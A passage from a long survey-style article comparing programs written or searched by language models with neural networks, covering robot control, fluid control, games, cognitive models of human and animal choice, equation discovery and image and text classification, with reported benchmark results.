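This approach failed on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb, jump and collect keys before scoring anything. In a separate search, Codex reduced the character's distance to the first key from 72 to 28 but scored nothing. One of the 342 attempts reached 400 points, but its program only replays a fixed list of 86 blocks of button presses, lasting 1,769 steps. That works because Weng's set-up had switched off the random repetition of actions that researchers often use to stop players from memorising a route. If one jump went slightly wrong, the program would carry on pressing the same buttons. It is readable, runs without a network and scores points, but it cannot respond to what happens in the game. Weng treats it as a failure, and thinks such games need programs that can search, remember and recover from mistakes.

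### Walking robots and a copy of the physics

Weng's results on simulated robots look even better at first. Ant is a four-legged robot with eight joints in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The program receives the robot's position, speed, tilt and joint angles, and must set the force at each joint to make the robot run forward. Codex began with a rhythm that swings the left and right legs in opposite phase, which scored an average of 2,291. Steering corrections and a more detailed rhythm raised the average to 3,162, after which further tuning stopped helping.

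Codex then gave the program a way to look ahead. Before each real step, the program makes dozens of small random changes to the planned leg movements, simulates a few steps of each version in its own copy of the physics, and carries out the first step of the best one. It then reads the robot's new state and repeats the process. This raised the score to an average of 6,005 over five runs. A similar program for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837. Weng puts both scores in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning.

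These programs have more information than a typical trained network because they contain the simulator. One version of the Ant program compares 48 plans of eight steps each, so it simulates 384 steps for every step the robot takes. A five-run test of that version added 5,000 steps to Weng's running total, which leaves out the roughly 1.9 million steps that the planner simulated. This may be good enough for an engineer who has a good model of a robot, but it is not evidence that code learns to walk from less experience than a network.

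Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, tested code without that advantage. Their system, PromptPO, gives Gemini 3 Pro a Python description of what the policy observes, what it can do and how it earns reward, but not the dynamics, which are the rules for how an action changes the world. The model writes a function that summarises a run, then ten candidate policies. PromptPO runs all ten, has the model compare the best one with earlier attempts in a few sentences, and then prompts it for new candidates.

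The code matched or beat the best of several reinforcement-learning methods on 15 of 19 tasks. On 11 of the 19, it needed less than a tenth as many interactions. The tasks included opening a drawer with a simulated robot arm, giving insulin to a simulated patient and merging self-driving cars onto a simulated motorway.

Two of the 15 count as matches only because PromptPO and the networks both failed to discover the same rule. In these randomly generated mazes, the player must step on two special squares, in order, before the goal gives a reward. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the language model about the squares, it wrote a program that used them. A reinforcement-learning network can't easily use a written hint like that. On the easier mazes, the code estimated how each type of square behaved and ran a standard planning method at every step, though nobody had suggested this approach.

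All four losses were on MuJoCo tasks (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Inverted Pendulum). For these tasks, PromptPO wrote proportional controllers, which push a joint harder the further it is from its target, and adjusted their settings from round to round. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill suspect that language models struggle when actions are forces at individual joints. PromptPO did well with the robot arm, where an action moves the hand by a chosen distance and the simulation computes the joint movements.

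The two sets of MuJoCo results are therefore compatible. Weng's program could test a movement in a copy of the physics before making it, whereas PromptPO's had to calculate the right forces from a formula. For feedback, Codex could watch videos and study individual steps, while PromptPO received only totals and summaries of whole runs.

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill acknowledge the unequal starting points. They wanted to know how far a language model's earlier training can replace practice, so they deliberately compared the model with networks trained from scratch. They argue that this is fair in practice because an engineer can choose either method. They also took steps to catch solutions that the model might have memorized.

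Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *EvoPolicyGym*, credit Weng's post as their starting point and add much stricter testing. Each coding agent gets 128 practice runs on each of 16 tasks. A server then uses 16 hidden cases to choose the agent's best program and scores that program on 32 others. The agents see results only from the practice runs, so they can't tune a program to the final test. For most tasks the program receives exact numbers, such as positions and speeds. In four maze-like games it receives a grid of symbols, and it has to work from images in only one task, a car race.

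On HalfCheetah, the best score was 606, compared with Weng's 11,837. On Ant, the best was 990, about what the robot could score by standing still, since it earns roughly one point for each of 1,000 steps that it stays upright. Practice time does not explain the gap, because the 128 runs come to at most 128,000 steps and Weng counted 106,300 for Ant. The look-ahead planner does not fully explain it either, because Weng's robot scored 3,162 without one. Weng published a successful project, whereas Wang and colleagues report a single run for every agent and task, whatever the result. As with the Berkeley group's searches, one strong run is a poor predictor of how the next will perform.

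In the car race, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 604 and 602, and two weaker agents scored 233 and 25. Random driving scored about −30, and researchers usually treat 900 as solving the race. In three of the four maze-like games, where a program has to remember what it has seen and open a locked door, the weaker agents scored zero and the stronger two scored above 0.9 out of 1. Programs for the car race and the maze-like games were much longer than those for tasks that mainly need tuning. GPT-5.5's averaged about 68 branches, compared with about 9 on the tuning tasks. Wang and colleagues left out trained networks because 128 runs are far too few to train one, so the benchmark compares coding agents only with one another and cannot show whether code matches a network.

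### Fluids, with the same budget for both sides

*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) makes a comparison that is fairer to the networks. Coding agents wrote programs to control moving fluids, for instance by using small jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. On each of 13 simulated tasks, the agents could use only as many simulation steps as the networks had used in training, and runs they stopped early counted toward that limit. The programs received the same sensor readings as the networks. They could not contain a neural network, read hidden variables or copy the simulator to look ahead, which rules out the method behind Weng's Ant.

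The best program beat the best network on eight tasks, equalled it on two and fell short on three. The strongest result was for turbulent flow between two walls, where the program cut drag by nearly 40% and the best network by about 30%. At each point on a wall, the program calculates

action = −0.264 × v + 0.211 × u

where u is how fast the fluid there is moving along the wall, and v how fast it is moving towards or away from it, both relative to the average for that wall. The program then averages each action with its neighbours, subtracts the overall mean and limits the result to between −0.3 and 0.3. When the researchers removed the step that makes the speeds relative, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, which tells an engineer that the differences between places matter more than the speeds themselves.

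Another program uses five jets to keep a thin film of liquid even as it flows down a surface. It measures the shape of each wave upstream and waits 11 steps before acting, which is about how long the wave takes to arrive. When Garnier and colleagues increased the number of jets to ten, the agent kept the same structure and changed a few numbers, including the wait, which it shortened to 8 steps. After about 500 more simulated runs, the new program also beat the best network.

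Some of the programs are less satisfying. One stirs two fluids together by alternating between two actions every 42 steps, without using any sensor readings. Another follows a fixed curve with 18 points. Like the Montezuma program, both replay fixed actions and may stop working if the fluid starts in a different state. A third multiplies its sensor readings by a list of fitted weights, which makes it close to a very small neural network. It scored slightly below the best network on the original 80-step task. When the researchers extended the run to 400 steps, it and one of the trained networks stayed stable, while the PPO network lost control.

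Equal simulation budgets don't account for the language model's earlier training, and GPT-5.5 has presumably read a good deal about fluid control. Garnier and colleagues do report the agents' running costs, which averaged $11.90 per task for Codex, the main one. Gemini 3 Pro, with the same instructions and budget, produced programs that scored less than half as well, so the result depends heavily on which model writes the code.

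### Games against opponents

In a game with opponents, a policy that beats one opponent may lose badly to another. Policy-Space Response Oracles, a standard method for such games, builds a collection of players. In rock-paper-scissors, it might start with a player that always chooses rock, add one that always chooses paper to beat it, then add one that beats the best mixture of those two, and so on. Normally each new player is a neural network trained by deep reinforcement learning. Hennes, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Space Response Oracles*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write each new player as a program instead. The model received the rules of the game and either the code of the current opponents or a description of them.

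The players competed at rock-paper-scissors over 1,000 throws against 43 programs, mostly from past international competitions. Repeated throws reward spotting an opponent's habits. Scores are wins minus losses.

| Player | Average against all 43 | Heaviest average loss to any one |
|---|---|---|
| Code, revised after each losing attempt | +160 | 38 |
| Code, improved with AlphaEvolve | +51 | 25 |
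| Language model choosing every throw (Gemma 3) | +193 | 67 |
| Networks trained by reinforcement learning | −109 | 423 |

The code easily beat the trained networks, but they were weak opponents. They did much worse than a player choosing at random, which would break even on average against any opponent. Gemma 3, a language model, won more on average than the code but lost more heavily to its toughest opponent. It also needed 1,000 calls for a single game, while a finished program needs none. Here the code comes close to replacing a neural network that plays the game directly, although a different model wrote the code.

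The best individual program averaged 238, which would have placed it between second and third in the competition. It combines 32 methods of predicting the opponent's next throw by a weighted vote. Each method's weight is proportional to the fifth power of its recent score, so a method that has done twice as well gets 32 times the weight. The program also works out what an opponent using its own best method would expect it to do, and plays accordingly. A reader can follow all of this in the comments, but would find it hard to predict a particular throw. Past winners of the competition also kept many predictors and relied on the most successful, and Hennes and colleagues accept that the language model probably knew strategies for such a familiar game.

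They also tried a small version of poker with six cards, over 100 hands. AlphaEvolve's code averaged 49 against three opponents, compared with 13 for the trained networks and 40 for a nearly perfect strategy calculated by a conventional algorithm. The code did better than the calculated strategy because it adapts. It estimates how often the opponent folds and uses that to decide whether a raise is worth the risk, so it stops bluffing against a player who always calls and bluffs constantly against one who always folds. It lost to the calculated strategy by only 4. But two of the three opponents were very simple, so the average is weak evidence of how the program would do against good players.

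Both games are small enough for a language model to read a full description of the situation. Hennes and colleagues leave open whether the method could work in StarCraft, a strategy game in which a player must track a large map and many units at once.

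## Can searched programs replace neural networks that predict data?

A program can also predict what something else will do. Psychologists, for example, build models that predict a person's or an animal's next choice from its earlier ones. They have usually had to pick between two kinds. A short symbolic model, made of a few equations or lines of code, is a readable hypothesis about how the subject learns, but it fails to predict much of the subject's behavior. A neural network predicts better, but nobody can read a hypothesis from its weights.

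Many of these experiments use a bandit task, named after the slot machine. The subject chooses again and again between options whose rewards change over time. The classic symbolic model stores a value for each option and updates the chosen one:

value = value + rate × (reward − value)

If an option's value is 50, the reward is 80 and the learning rate is 0.3, the new value is 59. The model then gives higher-valued options a higher probability of being chosen next. The usual alternative is a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of unlabelled numbers from each choice to the next and can learn almost any pattern in the history.

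Researchers score both programs and neural networks by normalised likelihood, the geometric mean of the probabilities that a model gave to the subject's actual choices. Guessing at random between two options scores 0.5. Small differences in score compound, so over 1,000 choices, a model that scores 0.605 makes the data about 4,000 times as probable as one that scores 0.600.

One compromise is to shrink the network. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with one to four units often predict better than classical models. Program search instead starts with a short symbolic model and tries to improve its predictions.

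### CogFunSearch: people, rats and flies

*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) introduced CogFunSearch, a version of FunSearch adapted to this problem. The data came from 862 people choosing between four keys, 20 rats choosing between two ports to poke their noses into, and 347 fruit flies choosing between two odours. The language model writes the structure of a program and leaves up to ten numbers blank, such as the learning rate. An optimiser fits these numbers to each subject's choices, and the evaluator scores the program on choices that the optimiser didn't use.

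For all three species, the programs found by the search predicted choices better than the best hand-made models, which specialists had worked on for years. The best program for people gradually moved the values of the options towards their average and counted the choices since the person last switched. In the best program for rats, a reward for one option also changed the value of the other.

Accounts of how CogFunSearch did against recurrent networks conflict. An early version, which Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues describe in *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (2025), covered only rats, and a simple network clearly beat its programs. In a thread the same month, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models* (2025), the lead author called the programs for all three species "on par" with a network. In a 2026 paper,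 many of the same researchers say that earlier searches of this kind had not matched networks. It seems most likely that CogFunSearch closed most of the gap and left the network slightly ahead.

### Rock-paper-scissors and the price of complexity

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to model how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. The human data came from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played up to 300 rounds against one of 15 bots. Seven bots follow a pattern, such as cycling from rock to paper to scissors, and the other eight look for patterns in the player's moves and counter them. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the smaller GPT OSS 120B each play 20 games against every bot. AlphaEvolve then used half of the games to search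 for programs that predict a player's next move, and the other half were kept for the final test.

The two strong alternatives to the programs were a recurrent network and a formula from behavioural game theory that learns separate preferences for every pattern of the last two rounds. The programs predicted all five sets of players better than the formula did. They predicted people and GPT OSS 120B about as well as the network did, and the other three language models better. Wang and colleagues think the network fitted quirks of its training games. The networks had only 8 or 16 units per layer and a few tens of thousands of choices to learn from, so a larger dataset might favour them.

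AlphaEvolve also scored each program on simplicity, using a measure called Halstead effort. It treats code as a string of operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables and numbers:

volume = (N₁ + N₂) × log₂(η₁ + η₂)

difficulty = (η₁ / 2) × (N₂ / η₂)

effort = difficulty × volume

N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of operators and operands, and η₁ and η₂ are the numbers of different ones. Ignoring brackets, the classic learning rule above has four operators, all different, and five operands, three of them different. Its volume is 25.3, its difficulty is 3.3 and its effort is about 84. A rule that overwrites the old value, `value = reward`, has an effort of about 2.4.

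The measure does not account for what the code means. Replacing every variable name with a random letter does not change the measured effort, and the two-line Collatz loop counts as simple even though nobody can predict how long it will run.

Many programs predicted almost equally well, so Wang and colleagues studied the simplest one whose score was within 0.005 of the best. If three programs scored 0.500, 0.497 and 0.494, and each was simpler than the one before, this rule would pick the second. With a margin of 0.01, it would pick the third, which might contain different ideas, so the conclusions depend partly on the margin.

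All the chosen programs learn how well each move pays and keep some record of the opponent's habits. They differ in the detail:

| Player | Record of the opponent | Also learns from moves it didn't play |
|---|---|---|
| People | how often each move comes up | no |
| GPT OSS 120B | how often each move comes up | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | which move follows which | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | which move follows the last two | yes |

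The two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 also won more often than people and found the bots' patterns sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that they won more because they keep more complex records of the opponent. For example, a bot that cycles through the moves plays each one a third of the time, so a simple count of its moves doesn't help predict the next one, but a record of which move follows which does.

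Based on the code, the language models' advantage may come as much from a payoff table that uses exact last moves, or from learning about moves they didn't play, as from a larger record of the opponent. People did especially badly against two bots that choose according to who won the last round. Who won depends on both players' moves, so a record of the opponent's moves alone isn't enough to predict these bots. The payoff table in the Gemini programs can predict them because it has a separate entry for every pair of last moves. The table in the human program uses a running average of the opponent's moves instead of the exact last move, which makes the pattern harder to detect.

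Wang and colleagues also replayed the recorded games and had the chosen programs pick a move at each point. The programs' win rates came close to those of the players they imitate. About 70 lines of code can therefore replace Gemini 2.5 Pro in these recorded games, but a replay doesn't show how the code would do in live play.

### Matching the network in code too long to read

*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) presents DataDIVER, a system meant to close the remaining gap in predicting animal choices. It runs AlphaEvolve in two stages on CogFunSearch's three datasets and two more, one from monkeys and one from rats doing a more complicated task.

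The first stage scores programs only on how well they predict the data. The best programs scored within 0.05 percentage points of recurrent networks on average across the five datasets. They beat the networks on three datasets and lost by 0.9 points on the human dataset. To the researchers' knowledge, purely symbolic models had never before matched networks on data of this kind.

These programs run without a neural network, but they are hard to read. Their Halstead effort averages nearly 13 times that of the hand-made models, and Kasenberg and colleagues call them repetitive and overwhelmingly long. The second stage therefore rewards simpler programs and rejects any that lose too much of the improvement over the hand-made model. A language model then rewrites the winner to be clearer, and an automatic check confirms that the program's output hasn't changed.

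| Improvement the program had to keep | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | How the researchers found it to read |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | often not fully understandable |
| 75% | 14% | understandable with moderate effort |
| 50% | 10% | readily understandable |

The simplest programs had lower Halstead effort than the hand-made models and usually predicted better. But the easily readable code kept only about half of the improvement, and on three of the five datasets the full improvement was only about half a percentage point. On the human data it was 5.8 points, so even half of it is a large gain.

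The readable programs also led to discoveries. In the program for the human task, the latest reward overwrites the value of the chosen option, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average reward. A high reward on the last choice should therefore make a person repeat it, but high rewards further back should make the person switch, because they raise the average and so the values of only the other options. The classic learning rule instead predicts that past rewards encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues found the pattern the program predicts in the data.

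Some programs also predicted that a single switch erases the habit built up by a long run of the same choice. In the data, people's likelihood of returning to an option rose with the length of the run, up to about five choices, and then fell. For monkeys, the programs separated an option's novelty from its value, whereas earlier models treated novelty as an extra reward. Those earlier models consistently underestimated how strongly monkeys initially favor a new image.

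### Equations from tables of numbers

When scientists can measure everything a model describes, they can search for a formula directly, which is called symbolic regression. A language model proposes a form such as a·x + b·sin(x), an optimiser fits a and b to the data, and the remaining error guides the next proposal. Garnier and colleagues found a two-term rule for reducing drag, which is about as short as such formulas get, though it controls a flow instead of describing one. Ordinary symbolic regression can't be applied directly to bandit tasks, because nobody can measure the values an animal assigns to its options.

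Scores on the older tests are now very high. *InsightSR* (2026) reports exactly recovering 95% of a set of physics equations that is named after Richard Feynman. But the training data of language models probably includes these equations, so a model may remember them instead of finding them. Researchers built LLM-SRBench, a set of 239 problems, to make remembering harder. *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that some of the problems take a known law and solve it for a different variable. For example, Newton's law of gravity could be rewritten as a formula for distance. The other 128 problems combine known scientific terms with invented ones.

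On the science problems in LLM-SRBench, InsightSR reports accuracy of 92% in materials science, 67% in chemistry, 50% in biology and 41% in physics. *L2G-SR* (2026) reports more recent records, set with two small language models, for numerical fit and for accuracy to within 1%. These scores measure how close a formula's predictions are to the correct values.

Finding the right formula is much harder. Symbolic accuracy measures how often a method finds a formula mathematically equivalent to the true one, apart from its constants, as judged by a language model. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit percentages for every method it compares. Those methods differ from the ones InsightSR was tested against, so the figures aren't directly comparable, and newer methods may do better.

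A formula can make accurate predictions and still be wrong. For x between −0.5 and 0.5, the expression x − x³/6 stays within 0.1% of sin(x), but at x = 3 it gives −1.5, while sin(3) is 0.14. The formula would pass a test on the narrow range, and only data from outside that range would reveal the error. The benchmarks also mostly rank equation finders against one another, so they provide little evidence about whether a formula can replace a network trained on the same data.

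*Interpretable abstractions of artificial neural networks predict behavior and neural activity* moves more directly from network to formula, deriving formulas from a trained network that modelled how people gather information. In 89 people doing a different task, the formulas predicted choices better than a standard rule that gives a bonus to options a person has seldom tried.

### Programs that learn the rules of a game

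The rules of a game can also be used for prediction, because they determine which position follows from a given position and move. A code world model is a program, written by a language model, that computes that next position for a particular game. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), the language model reads the rules in plain English and some recorded games, then writes functions that list the legal moves, apply a move and recognise the end of the game. Each recorded move becomes a test. When the program fails a test, the language model uses the error to repair the code.

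The program only encodes the rules, so a conventional planner has to choose the moves. It plays out many continuations inside the program and favours moves that tend to lead to wins. The language model can also write functions that estimate how good a position is, and a tournament determines which is best. No neural network needs to run during the game.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tested this on tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, with programs that predicted every recorded move correctly. In Connect Four, the program and planner won 29 games to 1 against the language model that had written the program. The paper's experiments cost about $2 in total. Language models already know Connect Four, so the result mostly shows that search plays better than a language model choosing moves directly.

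A program can pass every test and still be a poor basis for play. If a rare rule, such as a draw by repetition, never applies in the recorded games, a program without that rule can get a perfect score. The planner may then choose moves that lead to the positions where the program is wrong.

Hidden information makes the task much harder. In a card game, the program also has to guess which hands the other players could hold from what one player has seen. *Code Synthesis for Improving Agentic Decision Making* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the programs begin to overfit and that gin rummy is too hard. When the recordings show only what the players saw, finding a correct program can take hundreds of attempts.

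A test that checks only whether a program could produce the observations can accept a wrong program. Suppose a dice game uses a four-sided die but the program rolls a six-sided one. The program can produce everything the players see, so it passes the test. Comparing likelihoods reveals the error, because over ten rolls the four-sided die makes the observations about 58 times as probable as the six-sided one.

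For complicated games, Murphy's team uses code only to check whether a move is legal, and a language model still chooses the moves. In one chess competition, illegal moves caused 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses. With code checking its moves, the model made only legal moves in all 145 games that the team tried. In 9 of 16 games, it won most of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

For single-player games, the team also had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the whole strategy as code. This code had an average score of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting, and cost almost nothing to run.

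### A good fit does not identify the mechanism

Two programs can make identical predictions while describing different processes in an animal's brain. Suppose a rat chooses between left and right. One program keeps a value for each side. After every choice, it multiplies both values by 0.8, adds 0.2 to the chosen side if the choice was rewarded, and bases the next choice on the difference between the values. A second program keeps a single number. After every choice, it multiplies that number by 0.8, then adds 0.2 for a reward on the left or subtracts 0.2 for a reward on the right.

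If the rat gets a reward on the left and then one on the right, the first program stores the values 0.16 and 0.2, a difference of −0.04. The other program stores a single number, also −0.04. That number equals the difference after every possible history, so choice data cannot distinguish the programs, however much is collected. But a neuroscientist would look for two signals in the brain under the first program and one under the other.

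The programs can be told apart only if the rules change, for example if the rat forgets the side it didn't choose at a different rate from the side it chose. DataDIVER's programs for rats keep two values, and Kasenberg and colleagues argue that keeping both helps the programs predict because it allows such differences.

A reader can follow every line of a program and still misunderstand its mechanism. When Kasenberg and colleagues first read the programs for the human task, they thought the chosen option's value changed gradually, as in the classic learning rule. They had to automatically remove or replace parts of the code and check whether the predictions got worse to learn that the programs overwrite the value instead.

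Wang and colleagues call their programs hypotheses that fit the data, and they don't claim to have found how people or language models decide. As a check, they took all the programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro that had the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity, and had a language model list the ideas in them. Nearly all the programs learned the value of moves, and most of those that fitted well also modelled the opponent. The check did not cover how detailed the opponent model was, which is the difference they emphasise. Agreement between programs is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they were all written by one language model, trained on the same theories.

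Comparisons with neural networks can also mislead. *Excessive Flexibility?* explains that a recurrent network can adapt to individual differences as it sees more of a person's choices. The network may therefore predict better than a symbolic model, even one with the right learning rule, because it is better at working out what kind of learner the person is.

Experiments designed to distinguish between the candidates provide better evidence. AutoCog, the system in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026), simulates competing theories and runs experiments for which their predictions differ. It keeps a theory only if that theory captures people's behaviour better than its rivals. *auto-psych* (2026) describes a similar system that studies how people judge whether a sequence looks random. In tests on simulated data, it recovered the model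 that generated the data, even when that model was psychologically strange. With real people, it found models that fitted significantly better than the ones it started from, though most were modest revisions of them.

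## Which tasks still resist code that contains no neural network?

The programs that predict animals' choices start from short lists of actions and rewards, and the inlining rule that Google found by search could start from 38 ready-made measurements. In both cases, people had already reduced the problem to a few named numbers. A photograph comes with no such numbers. Even a colour picture only 32 pixels wide and 32 high is a list of 3,072 brightness values, and no single value means much. If the camera moves slightly, the value that came from a cat's ear now comes from the wall behind it, and any rule based on that value fails.

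Rules for recognising objects run into exceptions. A rule might say that a cat has pointed ears, whiskers and a tail, but a Manx cat has no tail, a sleeping cat may hide its ears, and a fox has all three. People recognise cats without relying on a definition they could write down. The rule also needs other code to find the ears, which is about as hard as finding the cat. Everyday language causes similar problems. "Great, another delay" is a complaint, but a program that counts good and bad words can misclassify it because "great" is usually praise.

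### Code that measures and trees that decide

A language model can try to write code for the missing measurements. In LeaPR, the method in *Programmatic Representation Learning with Language Models* (2025), the model writes many small functions called features. Each takes a raw input, such as a chess position, and returns one number. One of the simplest chess features returns the total value of White's pieces minus the total value of Black's.

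A decision tree combines the features by checking one condition at a time. One of the chess trees first checks whether White's lead in material is under 3 points, then whether the ratio of White's pieces to Black's is under 1.182, and then a condition on how many squares each side attacks. Positions with the same answers form a group, and the tree predicts the average result for that group.

LeaPR generates features in two ways. One adapts FunSearch by showing the language model existing features and how much the current predictor relies on each, then having it write ten more. The other, D-ID3, grows a decision tree and asks the language model for new features whenever it needs to split a group. Suppose a group holds four positions in which White's chances of winning are 10%, 20%, 80% and 90%. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 1,250. A feature that separates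 the two low positions from the two high ones leaves a variance of only 25 on each side. A feature that pairs 10 with 80 and 20 with 90 leaves 1,225 on each side, so D-ID3 would choose the first feature.

After collecting up to 1,000 features, LeaPR trains a random forest, which averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. The table shows the results for D-ID3 with GPT-5 mini. The last column shows the results for a random forest that received only the raw pixels or the raw chessboard.

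| Task | LeaPR | Best neural baseline | Forest on raw input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: error in White's chance of winning (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.248 |
| Chess: picks the same move as Stockfish, a top chess engine | 33.5% | 30.3% | 14.5% |
| MNIST: handwritten digits | 96.9% | 98.8% | 95.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST: items of clothing | 88.5% | 90.9% | 88.3% |
| Detecting AI-written text (F1 score out of 100) | 98.8 | 99.0 | not tested |

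In chess, LeaPR trained on only 200,000 positions roughly ties a neural network trained on 50 million, but its forests gain almost nothing from more data. The same kind of network keeps improving, and with 500 million positions it picks Stockfish's move 58.5% of the time. A good estimate of who is winning also doesn't guarantee good moves. When GPT-4o mini wrote the features, the error in that estimate fell slightly, to 0.156, but the program found Stockfish's move only 17.2% of the time.

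The image results are weaker evidence for the value of LeaPR's features than they appear, because a random forest trained on raw pixels does nearly as well. On digit recognition, LeaPR makes about two and a half times as many mistakes as the best network. LeaPR was at a disadvantage because the language model never saw the images, only labels such as "digit 0". It still wrote some clever features. One tells a 5 from an 8 by counting the places where a stroke ends, which an 8 does not have.

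In detecting AI-written text, LeaPR nearly matched the F1 score of Ghostbuster, a specialised detector. F1 combines the share of flagged texts that really are AI-written with the share of AI-written texts that are flagged. One of LeaPR's three most important features measures the share of quotation marks that are curly instead of straight. Human texts in the collection use almost entirely one kind or the other, while AI texts often mix them. This difference may reflect the settings of the writers' devices, so the program could fail on essays from elsewhere, though a reader can see this risk in the code.

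All of these programs run without a neural network, but their code can reach 50,000 lines. One late chess feature, about pawns close to promotion, takes 51 lines, and about a thousand functions of that length would add up to 50,000. Anyone who can program could read one such function, but someone who read them all would still have 500 trees to get through, each up to 50 questions deep.

Readable parts are still useful for finding mistakes. In one test, LeaPR had to tell land birds from water birds, using pictures in which most land birds appear in front of land. It correctly classified every land bird in front of land, but only 84% of those in front of water. When the researchers ranked the features by their contribution to one wrong prediction, two of the top three measured greenery, so the program was relying on the background. It also had features that described the bird's own colours,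 but they had little effect.

LeaPR computes every feature directly from the raw input, which the paper lists as its main limitation. A deep network computes features from other features over many layers, for instance shapes from edges and objects from shapes. According to the paper, programs will probably have to do the same to match networks in more complex domains.

### Photographs and medical scans

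ImageNet is the usual test of image recognition. Its standard version has 1,000 categories, including more than a hundred dog breeds. In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng doubts that code without a neural network can classify these images, because code is limited in what it can express, especially in complex perception. One developer has since used Claude Code and Codex to build a recogniser without neural networks for ten ImageNet classes. This is a much easier test, because a random guess is right one time in ten instead of one time in a thousand.

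Better evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of eight small image classifiers by hand, with no training. Some of the designs were meant to be easy to write, with named filters for colours and edges. The hand-written classifiers got 21% to 28% of pictures right. The same designs reached 49% to 71% after ordinary training on 45,000 labelled pictures.

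Ok and Lee think this is because a language model can explain what a word means but not what a weight on a pixel means. Letting Claude look at 192 pictures of each class hardly helped. The newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored a few points higher on the one design it tried. The rules did not let the model process the pictures with code or compute statistics for each class, so a long program search with a good evaluator might do better, though it would have a large gap to close.

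Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task*, came closer to such a search. Segmentation means marking which pixels of a scan belong to something, such as a tumour. Coding agents had labelled examples, a processor without a graphics card, and a score called Dice:

Dice = 2 × (pixels in both masks) / (pixels in the program's mask + pixels in the expert's mask)

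Cao and colleagues compared agents with nnU-Net, a standard system that trains a specialised network for each task. Some agents could use only classical methods, without neural networks, and had four hours, while others could train their own networks and had eight. The Dice score measures how much two masks overlap. If both masks cover 100 pixels and share 80, the score is 0.8.

| Mean Dice of the best program for each task | Without networks | With networks the agent trained | nnU-Net |
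|---|---|---|---|
| Nine tasks on flat images | 0.494 | 0.602 | 0.605 |
| Four tasks on 3D scans | 0.685 | 0.664 | 0.779 |

On 2D images, code without networks reached 82% of the specialist's score, and scores improved in all 22 matched comparisons when the agent could train a network. The 3D tasks are an exception only because of the limits on time and hardware. A 3D nnU-Net typically needed 27 hours on a graphics card, so the agents could not train good 3D networks in eight hours on an ordinary processor.

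Among these tasks, classical code fell furthest behind nnU-Net when the target varied a lot or had to be identified by its place in a larger structure. On one collection of X-rays of the heart's arteries, it scored 0.812 at marking the vessels, which stand out as dark, thin lines, against 0.876 for nnU-Net. Marking each named segment separately requires knowing how the whole tree of arteries fits together, and there it scored 0.255 against 0.381. Classical code scored higher than nnU-Net, 0.749 to 0.719, at outlining the main pumping chamber of a fetus's heart on ultrasound. That chamber is a dark area with a brighter wall, which is perhaps simple enough to describe in code. For abnormal masses inside the heart, which vary much more, classical code scored 0.483 and nnU-Net scored 0.804.

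### Words are easier than pixels, up to a point

Rules work better on text because words already have meanings. Ok and Lee also had Claude write classifiers that sort news articles into four topics. Claude saw the names of the topics and a list of 2,000 common words, but no articles. The simplest classifier, which adds up scores for the words in an article, got 84.5% right. The same design needed about 4,200 labelled articles to match that when trained from scratch.

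Answering questions is much harder. When Claude could design its own program for school science questions with four possible answers, it wrote 4,288 facts as plain sentences and a fixed procedure for looking them up. For "Which adaptation helps a bird fly?", the program matches the option "hollow bones" to the sentence "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly". That match scores 70, while the best match for any wrong option scores 22. The program is easy to correct because deleting one fact changes about one answer out of 3,530.

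This program answered 50.8% of the questions correctly, and 54.4% after Claude revised it over several generations. Guessing would get 25%, and a plain keyword search through the same sentences about 47%. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small pretrained language model, got 82.1% after further training on such questions. On harder exam questions from many subjects, the fact table did no better than guessing, because Claude had written facts about elementary science and little else. None of these programs can chain several facts to reach an answer.

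Ok and Lee then asked for a language model that could continue any text, without saying how they would test it. One of Claude's attempts wrote 59,000 words, counted which words followed which, and used the counts to choose the next word. Claude's two attempts averaged 37% on the science questions and about 26% on the other multiple-choice tests. At summarising news articles, they did worse than a program that copies the first three sentences. Whoever writes rules for open-ended language has to anticipate what people will ask, which isn't possible when people can ask anything.

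### Puzzles that split between code and direct answers

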